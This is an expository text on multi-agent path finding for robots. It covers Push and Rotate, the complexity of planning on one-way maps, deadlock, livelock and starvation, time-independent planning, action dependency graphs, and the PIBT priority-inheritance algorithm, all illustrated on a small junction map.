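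Push and Swap, which Luna and Bekris published in 2011, had the widest guarantee of the recent algorithms at the time. They presented it as complete, meaning that it finds a solution whenever one exists, for every connected map with at least two empty cells. In *Push and Rotate* (2013), de Wilde, ter Mors and Witteveen found solvable instances on which it fails. In one, two neighbouring agents on a ring must exchange places. They can do this by moving in the same direction around the ring, one by a single step and the other by four. Push and Swap instead moves one agent to its goal and treats it as fixed. It then fails because it looks for a junction where the second agent can get past the first, and a ring has none.

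Their own algorithm, Push and Rotate, repairs this and three other faults. It brings agents to their goals one at a time, each along a shortest path, and has three operations for agents that are in the way:

- *Push* moves an agent that isn't home yet out of the way, towards an empty cell.
- *Swap* is for an agent that push can't move, usually because it is already at its goal. The algorithm brings both agents to a cell with at least three neighbours, empties two of those neighbours, lets the agents trade places, and then reverses all the preparatory moves, so that only these two agents have changed position.
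- *Rotate* deals with the after-effects of swaps, each of which can leave a finished agent one step from its goal. When the displaced agents form a ring, they all advance by one cell, which takes the finished ones home. If the ring is full, the algorithm first pushes one agent out of it to make room.

In the junction, agent 1 moves into b and finds agent 2 in c. Push fails because c is a dead end, so the algorithm swaps them. Agent 1 steps into d, agent 2 goes through b to a, and agent 1 goes through b to c. Agent 2 then moves back to b, because a swap must leave each agent where the other one was, and finally returns to a, its goal. The plan has eight moves, including the two in agent 2's unnecessary trip from a to b and back. A clean-up pass removes any trip in which an agent leaves a cell and returns before another agent has used it. Here it deletes those two moves, leaving six, the fewest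 possible.

Before moving any agents, Push and Rotate divides the map into subproblems along the lines of the 1984 theory. It starts with the biconnected parts and the leftover junctions, and merges two of them if the distance between them is at most the number of empty cells minus two. On the six-cell map, u and v are one step apart, so they merge into one subproblem if three cells are empty but stay separate if only two are. Agents can swap only within a subproblem. If an agent belongs to one subproblem at the start and another at the goal, the algorithm reports that the instance has no solution.

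The order in which the algorithm solves the subproblems can also matter. Suppose two agents have to trade places at a junction, and a third agent from beyond a long corridor has the junction cell as its goal. If the third agent reaches its goal first, push isn't allowed to move it, and swap can't because it belongs to a different subproblem. The other two would then be stuck even though the instance has a solution, so the algorithm works out in advance which subproblems it has to finish first.

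The journal version of *Push and Rotate* proves that the algorithm is complete whenever at least two cells are empty. The guarantee comes with some loss of efficiency, because with k agents the plan can grow as k·n³ in the worst case, compared with the n³ bound from older theory. On a video game map with 13,765 cells and up to 2,000 agents, the number of moves was within a few percent of the total length of the agents' individual shortest paths. However, more than 85 percent of that map was empty, so most agents seldom met another agent.

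### Moves that agents can't take back

Swap and the three-tile trick in the 15-puzzle both work because the preparatory moves can be reversed. On a map with two-way edges, every legal move is also legal backwards. A feasible instance therefore stays feasible whatever the agents do, because they can always retrace their steps to the start and carry out a good plan from there. Suppose agent 1 sits in b, agent 2 sits in c, and each waits for the other's cell. They are in deadlock, but agent 1 can still step into d, and both agents can still reach their goals. If agents on such a map jam after a feasible start, a better joint plan still exists, so the jam is a coordination failure.

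One-way edges remove this protection. If agents could enter d but not leave it, the agent that moved there to let the other pass would never reach its goal. On a larger map, an agent may have several one-way moves available, only one of which leaves a path open for agents that arrive much later.

Nebel (2020) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Multi-Agent Pathfinding on Directed Graphs* that deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard when edges can be one-way. The proof translates 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, into path finding. A 3SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all.

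In the translation, each variable has an agent that must enter one of two cells, marked true and false, and can't go back. Each condition also has an agent, which can pass only through a cell that the variable agents have left free. If x₁ being true would meet a condition, that condition's agent can pass through the false cell for x₁, which is free only if the agent for x₁ entered the true cell. The variable agents can continue to their goals only after all the condition agents have passed. A plan therefore exists exactly when some choice satisfies every condition, so a fast test for feasibility would solve 3SAT quickly. With two-way edges the translation would fail, because a variable agent could stand in the true cell while some of the condition agents passed, then move to the false cell for the rest.

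The exact difficulty of the problem remained open for a while. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Here the proposed solution is a plan, and because there are up to n! configurations to pass through, even the shortest plan might be too long to check in polynomial time. On maps without directed loops, no agent ever enters the same cell twice, so n² moves are always enough, and Nebel showed that the problem is NP-complete there. The uncertain case was strongly connected maps, on which an agent can get from any cell to any other despite the one-way edges. Nebel conjectured that solvable instances on these maps always have plans of polynomial length, and called this the small solution hypothesis.

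Nebel proved it three years later. On a strongly connected map, every one-way edge is part of a loop, so an agent that has crossed it can return by going the rest of the way around. Other agents on the loop may have to go around as well. For example, suppose two agents are on a one-way ring of five cells and one takes a step forward. To undo that step, the agent has to take four more, and the other has to make a full circuit of five to stay out of its way, for a total of nine moves. In general, undoing a move takes at most on the order of n² moves, so the agents can in effect travel against the arrows, and the bound for two-way maps carries over with polynomial overhead. Rotations of full rings needed a separate proof, but the result is the same. Deciding whether a solution exists on one-way maps in general is NP-complete.

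Deciding whether a solution exists is easy on strongly connected maps. Botea and Surynek's *Multi-Agent Path Finding on Strongly Biconnected Digraphs* (2015) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for some of these maps, provided that two cells are empty. Nebel's *The Computational Complexity of Multi-Agent Pathfinding on Directed Graphs* (2023) extended polynomial-time decidability to all of them. One-way traffic alone therefore doesn't make the problem hard. The difficulty comes from moves that take an agent into a part of the map it can't leave, because the planner must choose correctly the first time, before the agents that depend on the choice have arrived.

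A joint plan takes little computation to find when agents have some spare room near a junction and can get back to where they were. Both conditions are properties of the shared space, so whoever designs it can provide them before any agent makes a decision. The designer can limit the number of agents, add side cells to long corridors, and make sure that one-way lanes lead back to where they began.

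## Deadlock: agents that block one another permanently

Agents can get stuck even when they have enough room to pass each other. Suppose the two agents at the junction each head straight for their goal and wait whenever the next cell is occupied. If agent 1 moves first, it enters b and waits for c, where agent 2 is waiting for b. If agent 2 moves first, it enters b and waits for a, where agent 1 is waiting for b. Waiting prevents the collision in b, but in either case the agents never move again.

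This is a deadlock, a state in which agents following their plans or rules never move again because each waits for a cell that another holds. Deadlock is a practical problem because many robots avoid collisions by stopping. In *Offline Time-Independent Multi-Agent Path Planning*, Okumura, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) point out the risk of deadlock in ORCA, a method in which each robot keeps adjusting its velocity to avoid its neighbours. Okumura and Tixeuil (2022) write in *Fault-Tolerant Offline Multi-Agent Path Planning* that when agents avoid collisions locally, the plan has to prevent deadlocks rather than collisions.

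### Four conditions from operating systems

Deadlock is an old problem in operating systems, where programs compete for memory, files and printers. In 1971 Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani listed four conditions that hold in every such deadlock, and each has a counterpart in path finding.

| Condition | Programs and resources | Agents and cells |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Only one program can use a resource at a time | Only one agent fits in a cell |
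| Hold and wait | A program keeps what it has while waiting for more | An agent stays in its cell while waiting for the next one |
| No preemption | Nobody can take a resource from a program that is still using it | Nobody can remove an agent from its cell |
| Circular wait | Each program in a ring waits for a resource that the next one holds | Each agent in a ring waits for the cell that the next one occupies |

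Since a deadlock needs all four conditions, breaking any one of them prevents it. An operating system can shut down a program and free its memory, or make each program request everything it needs at the start. Path finding offers fewer options. Mutual exclusion can't be removed because it is the ban on vertex conflicts. Hold and wait is hard to avoid because an agent always has to be somewhere. Even if each agent had to reserve its whole route before setting off, the agents at the junction would be stuck, because each would need a cell the other occupies.

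A planner can relax the third condition by ordering an agent to step aside, and priority inheritance rules do something similar without a central planner. If agents must stick to their paths, the planner can only try to prevent circular waiting.

Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, distinguishes three strategies for handling deadlock. Prevention makes deadlock impossible, avoidance disallows moves that would lead to one, and detection and recovery finds and resolves deadlocks after they occur. Müller finds that existing approaches in warehouse and factory logistics often neglect deadlock at the planning stage and leave it to rigid control rules.

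Unlike deadlock in operating systems, deadlock in path finding can occur without a circular wait. A program that finishes normally releases its resources, but in classical MAPF an agent that reaches its goal stays there. It can then block another agent forever without waiting for anything itself.

### Telling a deadlock from a queue

An agent standing still may be in a deadlock or just in a queue. To find out, draw an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent in the cell it needs next. Each agent needs one particular cell, and a cell holds one agent, so no agent has more than one arrow leaving it. Following the arrows from a waiting agent leads to one of four endings:

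- an agent that can move, in which case those behind it are in a traffic jam that may still clear;
- an agent already on the chain, which means that the agents in the loop are in deadlock;
- an agent that has reached its goal and will stay there, which blocks the others permanently;
- an agent that has broken down, which also blocks them permanently unless somebody repairs or removes it.

Twenty robots behind a slow one are therefore not in deadlock, however long they wait. But the last robot in the queue sees a robot in front of it that isn't moving, just as it would in a deadlock. A robot that relies only on a timer can easily mistake one for the other.

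A deadlock also differs from a collision in that each agent is in its own cell and none has made an illegal move, so a check for vertex and swap conflicts doesn't detect it. If collisions were the only failures counted, a permanently blocked warehouse would appear to have no failures.

A problem is infeasible when its map, starts and goals allow no solution, whereas a deadlock depends on what the agents will do next. Agents deadlocked at the junction can still reach their goals if the agent in b moves into d, but in the corridor without d, no change of plan would help.

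### Paths that work in any order

A planner could try to choose paths that can't deadlock, however late the agents are. Okumura and colleagues call this offline time-independent multi-agent path planning. It is offline because the planner fixes all paths before any agent moves, and time-independent because the paths specify where each agent goes but not when.

In this model, agents take turns in an order the planner doesn't know. On its turn, an agent moves to the next cell on its path if that cell is empty, and otherwise stays where it is. The order only has to be fair, which means every agent keeps getting turns, but one agent may get a thousand turns before another gets its first. A set of paths is a solution if all agents reach their goals under every fair order.

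Let πᵢ[k] be the cell agent i is in after k moves along its path. Here k counts moves and not time steps, so waiting doesn't increase it. Let tᵢ be the number of moves agent i has made so far. Okumura and colleagues define two kinds of potential deadlock:

- A potential cyclic deadlock is a ring of different agents i, j, …, l and a number of moves for each, such that πᵢ[tᵢ + 1] = πⱼ[tⱼ] and so on around the ring, up to πₗ[tₗ + 1] = πᵢ[tᵢ]. Each agent's next cell is the current cell of the next agent in the ring.
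- A potential terminal deadlock is a pair of agents i and j such that the goal of agent i lies on the path of agent j.

A cyclic deadlock is reachable if some order of turns brings all the agents in the ring to their deadlocked positions at the same time. A terminal deadlock is reachable if some order of turns puts agent i at its goal while agent j is one move from entering that cell.

Some potential deadlocks are unreachable. Suppose agent 1 starts in u and goes through v to w, while agent 2 starts behind it in s and follows the path s, u, v, u. They cross the edge between u and v in opposite directions, which is a potential cyclic deadlock. But agent 2 can't reach v until agent 1 has moved on to w, so this deadlock can't occur.

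Okumura and colleagues prove that a set of paths is a solution exactly when no deadlock of either kind is reachable. The proof that a reachable deadlock rules out a solution is short. In a cyclic deadlock, each agent in the ring is waiting for another to move, so none ever does. In a terminal deadlock, agent i stays at its goal and agent j can't get past it. Even if every agent gets plenty of turns from then on, making the order fair, the blocked agents still can't move.

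For the other direction, they count the moves that remain. Let Lᵢ be the number of moves in agent i's whole path, and define

φ = Σ (Lᵢ − tᵢ).

Agents only move forward along their paths, so φ never increases, and it is 0 exactly when every agent has finished. Suppose that no deadlock is reachable, and that φ is above 0 but stays the same while every agent gets at least one turn. Each unfinished agent has tried to move and found its next cell occupied. The occupant can't have finished, because a finished agent blocking an unfinished one would be a reachable terminal deadlock. So the occupant is also waiting for an unfinished agent. Because the number of agents is finite, this chain of waiting agents must return to an agent already on it. Those agents form a reachable cyclic deadlock, which contradicts the assumption.

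So φ falls by at least 1 in every period in which all agents get a turn. Every agent therefore arrives after at most as many such periods as there are moves in all the paths combined. The proof holds for any speeds and delays, as long as no agent stops for good.

### No such paths exist for the junction

The plan with makespan 4 for the junction sends agent 1 along a, b, d, b, c and agent 2 along c, b, a. Without its timing, it has two reachable deadlocks:

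- If agent 2 enters b before agent 1 leaves a, agent 1 waits for b and agent 2 waits for a.
- If agent 1 reaches d but returns to b before agent 2 leaves c, agent 1 waits for c and agent 2 waits for b.

φ starts at 4 + 2 = 6, and only one order of the six moves brings it to 0. Agent 1 has to move twice, then agent 2 twice, then agent 1 twice. If a coin toss decides each turn, two of the tosses have to go the right way, so the agents reach their goals only one time in four.

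Choosing different paths doesn't help, because every pair of paths has a reachable deadlock even though the instance is feasible. The only neighbour of c is b, so agent 1 has to enter c from b, and agent 2's path has to begin with a move from c to b. If agent 1 takes all the turns while agent 2 stays in c, agent 1 eventually stands in b with c as its next cell. Each agent then waits for the other's cell, and giving agent 2 turns from that point on doesn't free either of them.

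The layout matters more than the number of cells. If d had edges to a and c instead of to b, the four cells would form a ring. Agent 1 could go through b and agent 2 through d, and both would arrive under any fair order of turns.

Okumura and colleagues show more generally that every instance with a time-independent solution also has a classical one, but not the other way round. Requiring time independence can also lengthen paths. In one of their examples, a timed plan lets an agent take a short route that could lead to deadlock if the timing went wrong. The time-independent solution has to send that agent on a detour, which can be made arbitrarily long.

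### Why deadlocks are hard to find

Unlike a vertex or swap conflict, a deadlock can involve any number of agents, and comparing their paths in pairs may show nothing wrong. Okumura and colleagues give an example with three paths:

- agent 1 follows u, v, w;
- agent 2 follows v, x, y;
- agent 3 follows z, x, u.

No two of these agents cross the same edge in opposite directions. But if agent 3 moves first, it stands in x and waits for u, while agent 1 stands in u and waits for v, and agent 2 stands in v and waits for x.

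The detection method from Okumura and colleagues goes through the paths one at a time and stores chains of possible waits, such as "agent 1 in u waits for agent 2 in v". Each new path may extend a stored chain or join two, and a chain that forms a loop is a potential cyclic deadlock. In the worst case, the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of agents, but they report that the method is still fast enough when few paths share the same cells.

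They also prove that deciding whether a set of paths has a cyclic deadlock, either potential or reachable, is NP-complete. Their proof reduces from 3SAT, as Nebel's does for one-way maps. It turns the variables and conditions into a set of paths in which any deadlock is one huge ring of agents. The ring must take one of two routes at each variable, one for true and one for false, and must pass through one cell for each condition. The ring can close exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every condition.

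This makes a proposed time-independent solution hard to verify. The problem is co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for questions where a "no" is easy to prove. A single order of turns that ends in deadlock proves that a set of paths is unsafe, and a computer can check that order quickly. Showing that the paths are safe requires ruling out every such order, and nobody knows a short proof that works in general.

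| Question | Classical MAPF | Time-independent planning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this proposed solution correct? | Polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| Does a solution exist on a map with two-way edges? | Polynomial time | NP-hard, at least if no path may visit a cell twice |
| Does a solution exist on a map with one-way edges? | NP-complete | NP-hard |

The restriction in the second row comes from the proof, which imitates one-way edges by adding pairs of agents that block traffic in the wrong direction. If paths could visit a cell twice, these agents might step out of the way and come back, and the blockade would fail. The 2021 version therefore left the general case open. In a footnote to the 2022 conference version, Okumura and colleagues reported that they had proved the general case and that the proof would appear later. The journal version, *Offline Time-Independent Multiagent Path Planning*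 (Okumura, Bonnet and colleagues, 2023, *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*), calls the problem computationally intractable in its abstract without mentioning the restriction.

Planners can aim for a stricter condition that is easier to work with. A set of paths is safe if no path goes through another agent's goal and there is no potential cyclic deadlock, reachable or not. Okumura and colleagues used this condition to build an algorithm that resembles Conflict-Based Search (CBS). CBS forbids an agent to be in a cell at a certain time, while their algorithm forbids an agent to cross an edge in a certain direction. A map has finitely many edges, so their search always ends, even when no suitable paths exist. Basic CBS might never end in that case because it can keep adding constraints for later and later time steps.

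One relaxation ignores large deadlocks, on the grounds that deadlocks among many agents are rare. An m-tolerant solution rules out only deadlocks among at most m agents. Finding one is NP-hard even for m = 2, but in simulations the relaxation reduced the solvers' work.

The paths are easy to carry out once a planner has found them. In one demonstration, robots drove over a floor of tiles that each contained a small computer. Before moving, a robot sent a request to the tile beneath it. That tile then contacted the next one and reserved it if it was free. The robots had no central controller or shared clock during the run.

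### Keeping late robots in order

Since the junction has no time-independent solution, its agents have to coordinate while they move. One approach is to plan as if every robot will keep to schedule, and then control how the robots carry out the plan. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (Okumura et al., 2021) describes two ways of doing this. A controller can keep the robots synchronized, so that they all wait for the slowest one, or it can let them run at their own pace as long as they pass through each cell in the planned order. In a small example from the slides *PhD defense 2/2* (Okumura, 2023), an agent arrives at step 3 under the first policy and at step 2 under the second.

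Ma and colleagues' scheme, in which agents report when they have left a cell, preserves the planned order. Many later systems record that order in an action dependency graph. Each point in the graph is a move in the plan, and an arrow from one move to another means the second may start only after the first is finished. Some arrows connect one agent's successive moves, and others connect moves by two agents that use the same cell, so the later agent can't enter until the earlier one has left. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* describes a system in which agents report each finished move, and the system releases a move once all the moves it depends on are finished.

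For the four-step plan, leaving out the waits, the dependencies are:

| Move | What must be finished first |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent 1 goes from a to b | Nothing |
| 2. Agent 1 goes from b to d | Move 1 |
| 3. Agent 2 goes from c to b | Move 2, so that b is empty |
| 4. Agent 2 goes from b to a | Move 3, and move 1, so that a is empty |
| 5. Agent 1 goes from d to b | Move 2, and move 4, so that b is empty |
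| 6. Agent 1 goes from b to c | Move 5, and move 3, so that c is empty |

These rules allow only one order, which is the same one that avoided both deadlocks above.

The graph prevents deadlock if it is acyclic, meaning that no sequence of arrows leads from a move back to itself. Suppose some moves are unfinished but the system can't release any of them. Each must then depend on another unfinished move. If we trace these dependencies backwards, we must eventually reach the same move twice, because there are only finitely many moves, and an acyclic graph doesn't allow that. So at least one agent can always make its next move, and the number of unfinished moves falls to zero, just as φ did.

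A valid plan nearly always gives an acyclic graph, because its arrows either lead from earlier time steps to later ones or link moves in the same step when one agent follows directly behind another. A cycle can therefore consist only of moves in a single step, each into a cell that another agent is leaving. This happens when a ring of agents rotates or two agents swap cells. *A Holistic Architecture* so guarantees safe execution for any plan without vertex, swap or cycle conflicts, despite delays of any finite length.

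The guarantee adds some time. When one agent follows another in the junction plan, it now starts only after the agent in front has left the cell. All six moves happen one after another, so the four-step plan takes as long as six moves even when no agent is late.

Delays can also spread, because every agent behind a late one in the planned order has to wait. Okumura's slides show a plan for 60 agents with dense dependencies, through which a single delay affects other agents. The agents also have to keep reporting their progress, and Okumura doubts that it is easy to provide a network stable enough for a thousand or more of them.

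### Changing the order safely

Much of this waiting is unnecessary. Suppose an eastbound robot and a southbound robot are due to cross the same intersection, with the eastbound robot going first. If the eastbound robot is ten steps late, the southbound robot waits ten steps in front of an empty intersection. A controller could avoid this by reversing the arrow between them, so that the eastbound robot has to wait instead.

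At the junction, the same change would cause a deadlock. If agent 2 goes through b before agent 1 enters it, move 1 has to wait for move 4. But move 4 already has to wait for move 1, because agent 2 can't enter a until agent 1 has left it. The two arrows form a cycle, which is the first of the two deadlocks listed earlier. Letting agent 1 make both of its visits to b before agent 2 enters would create a cycle between moves 3 and 6, which is the other deadlock. A controller that rejects any reversal that creates a cycle would reject both of these changes.

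Several recent methods use this kind of test. *CREST* (2026) coordinates robots that rearrange the shelves in a warehouse. When one shelf has to wait for another to pass, the program tries reversing their order so that the first shelf's robot can keep carrying it. It also tries any other reversals this requires. It accepts the result only if the graph is still acyclic and the estimated makespan hasn't increased. It also abandons the change if the other shelf is already too close to the contested cell for the order to be reversed.

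*From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) keeps all paths fixed and searches for the passing order that works best in execution. The search starts from the current order, reverses some of its arrows and uses a predictor to estimate how well the robots would perform. It reverses arrows in groups because, in a passage that two robots use in opposite directions, reversing the order at one cell but not at the next would leave the robots face to face.

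A controller can also leave the order in which agents pass a crossing undecided until they arrive. Zahrádka and colleagues describe a method from 2024 that gives priority to whichever agent gets there first, while keeping execution safe. *BTPG-max* (2025) builds on it by looking for more pairs of agents whose order can be left undecided.

Reordering can't help when the late robot is on the wrong route. The program FlexSIPP, from *Precomputing Multi-Agent Path Replanning Using Temporal Flexibility* (2026), finds a new path for the delayed robot. The other robots keep their paths but may wait a little longer to let it through. This changes less than replanning for the whole group would, and it can handle several delays one after another.

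All the guarantees for late robots depend on the delays ending. A robot that breaks down in the middle of an aisle never finishes its move, so the system never releases the moves that depend on it. Okumura and Tixeuil study plans that still work after up to a fixed number of breakdowns. Each agent gets a main path, backup paths and rules for switching between them. Agents can detect whether an agent in a neighbouring cell has broken down.

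Planning for breakdowns is difficult because agents learn about them at different times. One agent may see a breakdown and switch to a backup path while another, farther away, is still unaware of it. The second agent's path must therefore be safe whether or not the first has switched. Each agent's route must also avoid every other agent's goal, because an agent that broke down there would block the goal permanently. Finding such plans is NP-hard, and for some instances none exist. At the junction, for example, if either agent breaks down in b, the other cannot reach its goal.

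## Livelock and rules about who yields

Agents in a deadlock stand still because each waits for another to make room. Requiring every blocked agent to make room doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two agents meet head-on in an aisle two cells wide, and both follow the rule "go forward if the cell ahead is empty, and otherwise change lanes". Both change lanes in the same time step, so they are still face to face. Then both change back, and the cycle repeats forever. The agents never collide, but they could have passed each other if one had stayed in its lane for a step.

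This is a livelock, in which agents keep acting but return to earlier configurations and never finish as a group. A rule that told both agents to wait would have produced a deadlock instead. A University of Cambridge lecture (2018) gives an example of such a rule from 1920s Kansas. When two trains approached each other at a crossing, both had to stop, and neither could start again until the other had gone.

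### Livelock, starvation and slow progress

In starvation, one agent never gets what it needs while the others make progress. For example, a robot in a side cell may have to give way to any robot already in the main aisle. If the traffic never leaves a gap, that robot never gets out. Throughput may still look excellent because the other robots keep delivering. *Starvation and Livelock*, a page from a Java programming tutorial, attributes starvation to "greedy" threads that tie up a shared resource for long periods.

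| Outcome | Movement | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | The agents involved never move again | None of them arrives |
| Livelock | The agents keep moving | Some may visit their goals, but the group never finishes |
| Starvation | The other agents move normally | One agent never arrives, while the others do |
| Slow progress | Agents move, wait or take detours | Everyone arrives eventually |

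Definitions of these terms vary. *A Uniform Classification of Common Concurrency Errors* (Fiedor, Křena and colleagues, 2010) defines starvation broadly enough to include deadlock and livelock. It also notes that some authors use "livelock" for cases where a low-priority task never gets to run, which are classed as starvation in the table.

A repeated configuration is a better sign of livelock than an agent moving away from its goal. In the four-step plan for the junction, agent 1 backs into d and then returns to b, but agent 2 has moved from c to a in the meantime, so the configuration is new. If the agents' moves depend only on the current configuration and involve no chance, a group that returns to an earlier configuration will repeat everything that followed it. The junction has twelve configurations, so agents following such a rule there either finish within eleven steps or never finish.

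This test is less useful for rules that involve memory or random draws, because the agents may act differently when a configuration repeats. Large maps also have too many configurations to wait for one to repeat, so experimenters usually set a time limit, although this alone doesn't distinguish a livelock from slow progress. In *winPIBT* (2019), for example, a run counted as a failure if the agents hadn't all finished after 1,000 steps.

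### Lending priority

A priority rule decides which of two competing agents goes first and which yields. A fixed order would get the two agents in the aisle past each other, but in a warehouse where robots keep getting new goals, it could starve the robot at the bottom of the order. Okumura, Machida and colleagues (2019), in *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding*, describe a rule whose order changes over time. Priority Inheritance with Backtracking (PIBT) plans only one time step ahead, as follows:

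1. Every agent updates its priority. An agent at its goal drops back to its starting value, a number between 0 and 1 that no other agent shares. All other agents add 1 to their priority.
2. The agents choose their next cells in order of priority. Each ranks its current cell and the neighbouring cells by their distance to its goal. If two cells are equally close, it prefers an empty one.
3. The agent reserves the first cell on its list that it may use. It skips cells that others have reserved, which prevents vertex conflicts.
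4. If an agent that hasn't chosen yet is standing in the reserved cell, it inherits the priority of the agent that reserved it and chooses immediately. It may not choose the cell that agent is coming from, because that would be a swap.
5. If the agent in the way finds a cell, both agents move. If it can't, it stays where it is and reports failure, and the agent that tried to displace it goes on to the next cell on its own list.

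Priority inheritance matters when three agents are involved. Suppose a high-priority agent needs the cell a low-priority agent occupies, and the low-priority agent's only exit is a cell that a medium-priority agent is about to enter. If the agents chose strictly in order of priority, the medium-priority agent would take the exit, and the low-priority agent would be stuck in the high-priority agent's way. Programmers of real-time systems call this priority inversion, and PIBT uses their remedy. The low-priority agent temporarily inherits the high priority, so it chooses before the medium-priority agent and takes the exit.

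Lending priority forces an agent to release its cell, which removes "no preemption", one of the four conditions for deadlock. An operating system can take memory from a program without having to move the program elsewhere, but an agent that gives up its cell needs another one. A forced release can therefore fail, which is why PIBT needs backtracking. In one of Okumura and colleagues' examples, a request passes through four agents before it reaches one that can't move. The agents pass the failure back along the chain until one of them finds another neighbour it can displace, and the agents behind it can then move.

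Forced release is harder when robots must turn before driving in a new direction. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (2026) notes that such a robot may need several actions to clear a cell, so its method plans several steps at a time. *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* (2025) also has agents consider short sequences of actions.

### Every agent arrives, but not together

The conference version of *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking* (2019) proves that if every pair of adjacent cells lies on a loop of at least three cells that visits no cell twice, every agent reaches its goal within diam(G) · |A| time steps of receiving it. Here diam(G) is the greatest distance between any two cells on the map, and |A| is the number of agents. For 100 agents on an empty 32-by-32 grid, the limit is 62 × 100 = 6,200 steps.

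The first step of the proof is to show that the agent with the highest priority can always take its preferred step, from its current cell u to a neighboring cell v. If v is empty, the agent moves there. If another agent, agent 2, is in v, agent 2 inherits the top priority and has to find another cell. If agent 2 failed, every agent it tried to displace would have failed too, as would every agent those agents tried to displace, and so on around the loop that contains u and v. But the last agent on that loop could have moved into u, which the first agent is leaving, so agent 2 must find a cell. The loop needs at least three cells because agent 2 can't move into u without swapping places with the first agent.

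The top agent therefore gets one step closer to its goal at every time step and arrives within diam(G) steps. Its priority then drops, and an agent still on its way becomes the top agent. Each agent gets a turn at the top, so the rule also prevents starvation on these maps. The proof assumes that full rings of agents can rotate. If rotation is forbidden, the same limit holds on biconnected maps with at least one empty cell.

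The theorem guarantees that each agent reaches its goal at some point, but not that all agents are at their goals at the same time, as classical MAPF requires. An agent that arrives drops to the lowest priority, so others can push it off its goal again. Okumura and colleagues call the property they prove reachability, and note that it isn't completeness. Reachability is enough for warehouse robots that get a new goal on arrival.

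A ring of five cells, p, q, r, s and t, is enough to produce the failure. Agent 1 has to go from p to q and agent 2 from q to p. This is solvable in four steps, since agent 1 can move to q and stay there while agent 2 goes the long way around. Every pair of adjacent cells lies on the ring, so the theorem applies. If agent 1 starts with the higher priority, PIBT produces this run:

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
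|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (goal q) | p | q | p | t | p |
| Agent 2 (goal p) | q | r | q | p | q |

In the first step, agent 1 moves to its goal and pushes agent 2 into r. Agent 2 now has the higher priority, and its shorter route to p leads back through q, so it pushes agent 1 off its goal. At step 2 the agents are back where they started, but agent 2 now goes first, and the same thing happens in the other direction. At step 4 agent 1 has priority again and the cycle repeats. Each agent visits its goal once every four steps, within the theorem's limit of 2 × 2 = 4 steps, but they are never both at their goals at the same time. This is a livelock, and because a solution exists, it is also a coordination failure. The same livelock occurs in longer rings.

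PIBT also fails in this way on open maps. The *winPIBT* experiments found livelocks on an empty 32-by-32 grid, where the theorem's condition holds, because agents moved back and forth around their goals as their priorities changed. Planning several steps ahead reduced the problem. Crowding makes failures more likely. In the conference paper's tests on a 49-by-49 game map, PIBT solved all instances with 50 agents but only 61 percent of those with 500. An algorithm related to Push and Swap solved 99 percent of the 500-agent instances.

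### The junction under PIBT

The theorem doesn't cover the junction, which has no loops. Suppose agent 1 again has the higher priority. In the first step it takes b, the cell closest to its goal. Agent 2 also prefers b, but agent 1 has reserved it, so agent 2 stays in c.

In the second step, agent 1 ranks c first, then b, and then a and d, which are equally far from c. It reserves c, so agent 2, which is in c, inherits agent 1's priority and looks for another cell. Agent 2 has only b and c on its list. It can't move to b, because agent 1 is there and the two would swap, and it can't stay in c, because agent 1 has reserved it. Agent 2 therefore reports failure and stays where it is. Agent 1 then tries the second cell on its list, its own cell b. Nobody else has reserved b, so agent 1 stays there and never considers d.

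By the third step, both priorities have gone up by 1 and nothing else has changed. Their order is the same, so the agents make the same choices at this and every later step. Agent 1 waits for c and agent 2 waits for b, so this is a deadlock. Someone who monitored only the agents' software might take it for a livelock, because the software keeps recalculating, but none of the calculations leads to a move. It isn't starvation either, because neither agent arrives.

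PIBT can therefore leave agents in deadlock on maps with dead ends or bridges, where forced release can fail. Even on maps where forced release always works, agents can keep displacing one another from their goals.

In both cases every step is free of collisions. Computer scientists distinguish safety, which means that nothing bad happens, from liveness, which means that something good eventually does. A local rule can guarantee safety one step at a time, because a run has no conflicts if the agents start in different cells and no step contains a conflict. It can't guarantee in the same way that the agents finish, because each step of a livelock may look reasonable to the agent that takes it. A rule that forbade all movement would guarantee safety but not liveness. Fiedor and colleagues point out that a finite piece of a run is enough to prove a safety error, while proving a liveness error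 may require showing that something will never happen.

### Changing who yields

One repair gives priority to agents that have no room to yield. Fujitani, Yamauchi and colleagues (2022), in *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance*, studied warehouses where dead-end branches, such as loading bays, often lead off a biconnected main area. An agent that has to leave a branch gets a temporary priority above all ordinary priorities, so it can push back an agent that is coming in. They show that agents always reach their deliveries without deadlock if, among other conditions, there are fewer agents than cells in the main area and no job starts and ends in the same branch. This repair doesn't apply to the junction because it has no main area.

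Okumura (2023), in *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, instead has the higher-priority agent yield when necessary. LaCAM searches through configurations and uses PIBT to suggest the next one. The improved version adds a swap operation, adapted from Push and Swap. When another agent occupies an agent's preferred cell, the program runs two quick simulations that ignore everyone else:

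- In the first, the agent keeps advancing while the other retreats. A swap is necessary if the other agent ends up in a dead end, or if the first agent reaches its goal and that goal is the next cell on the other's way home. It isn't necessary if the other agent reaches a cell with at least three neighbours.
- In the second, the roles are reversed. A swap is possible if the first agent reaches a cell with at least three neighbours, or is already in one, and impossible if it ends up in a dead end.

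If a swap is necessary and possible, the agent reverses its list of preferences and moves to the cell it had ranked last, pulling the other agent into the cell it leaves. In the junction, agent 2 is in a dead end and agent 1 is in b, which has three neighbours. Agent 1 therefore moves into d, agent 2 follows into b, and the agents complete the four-step plan.

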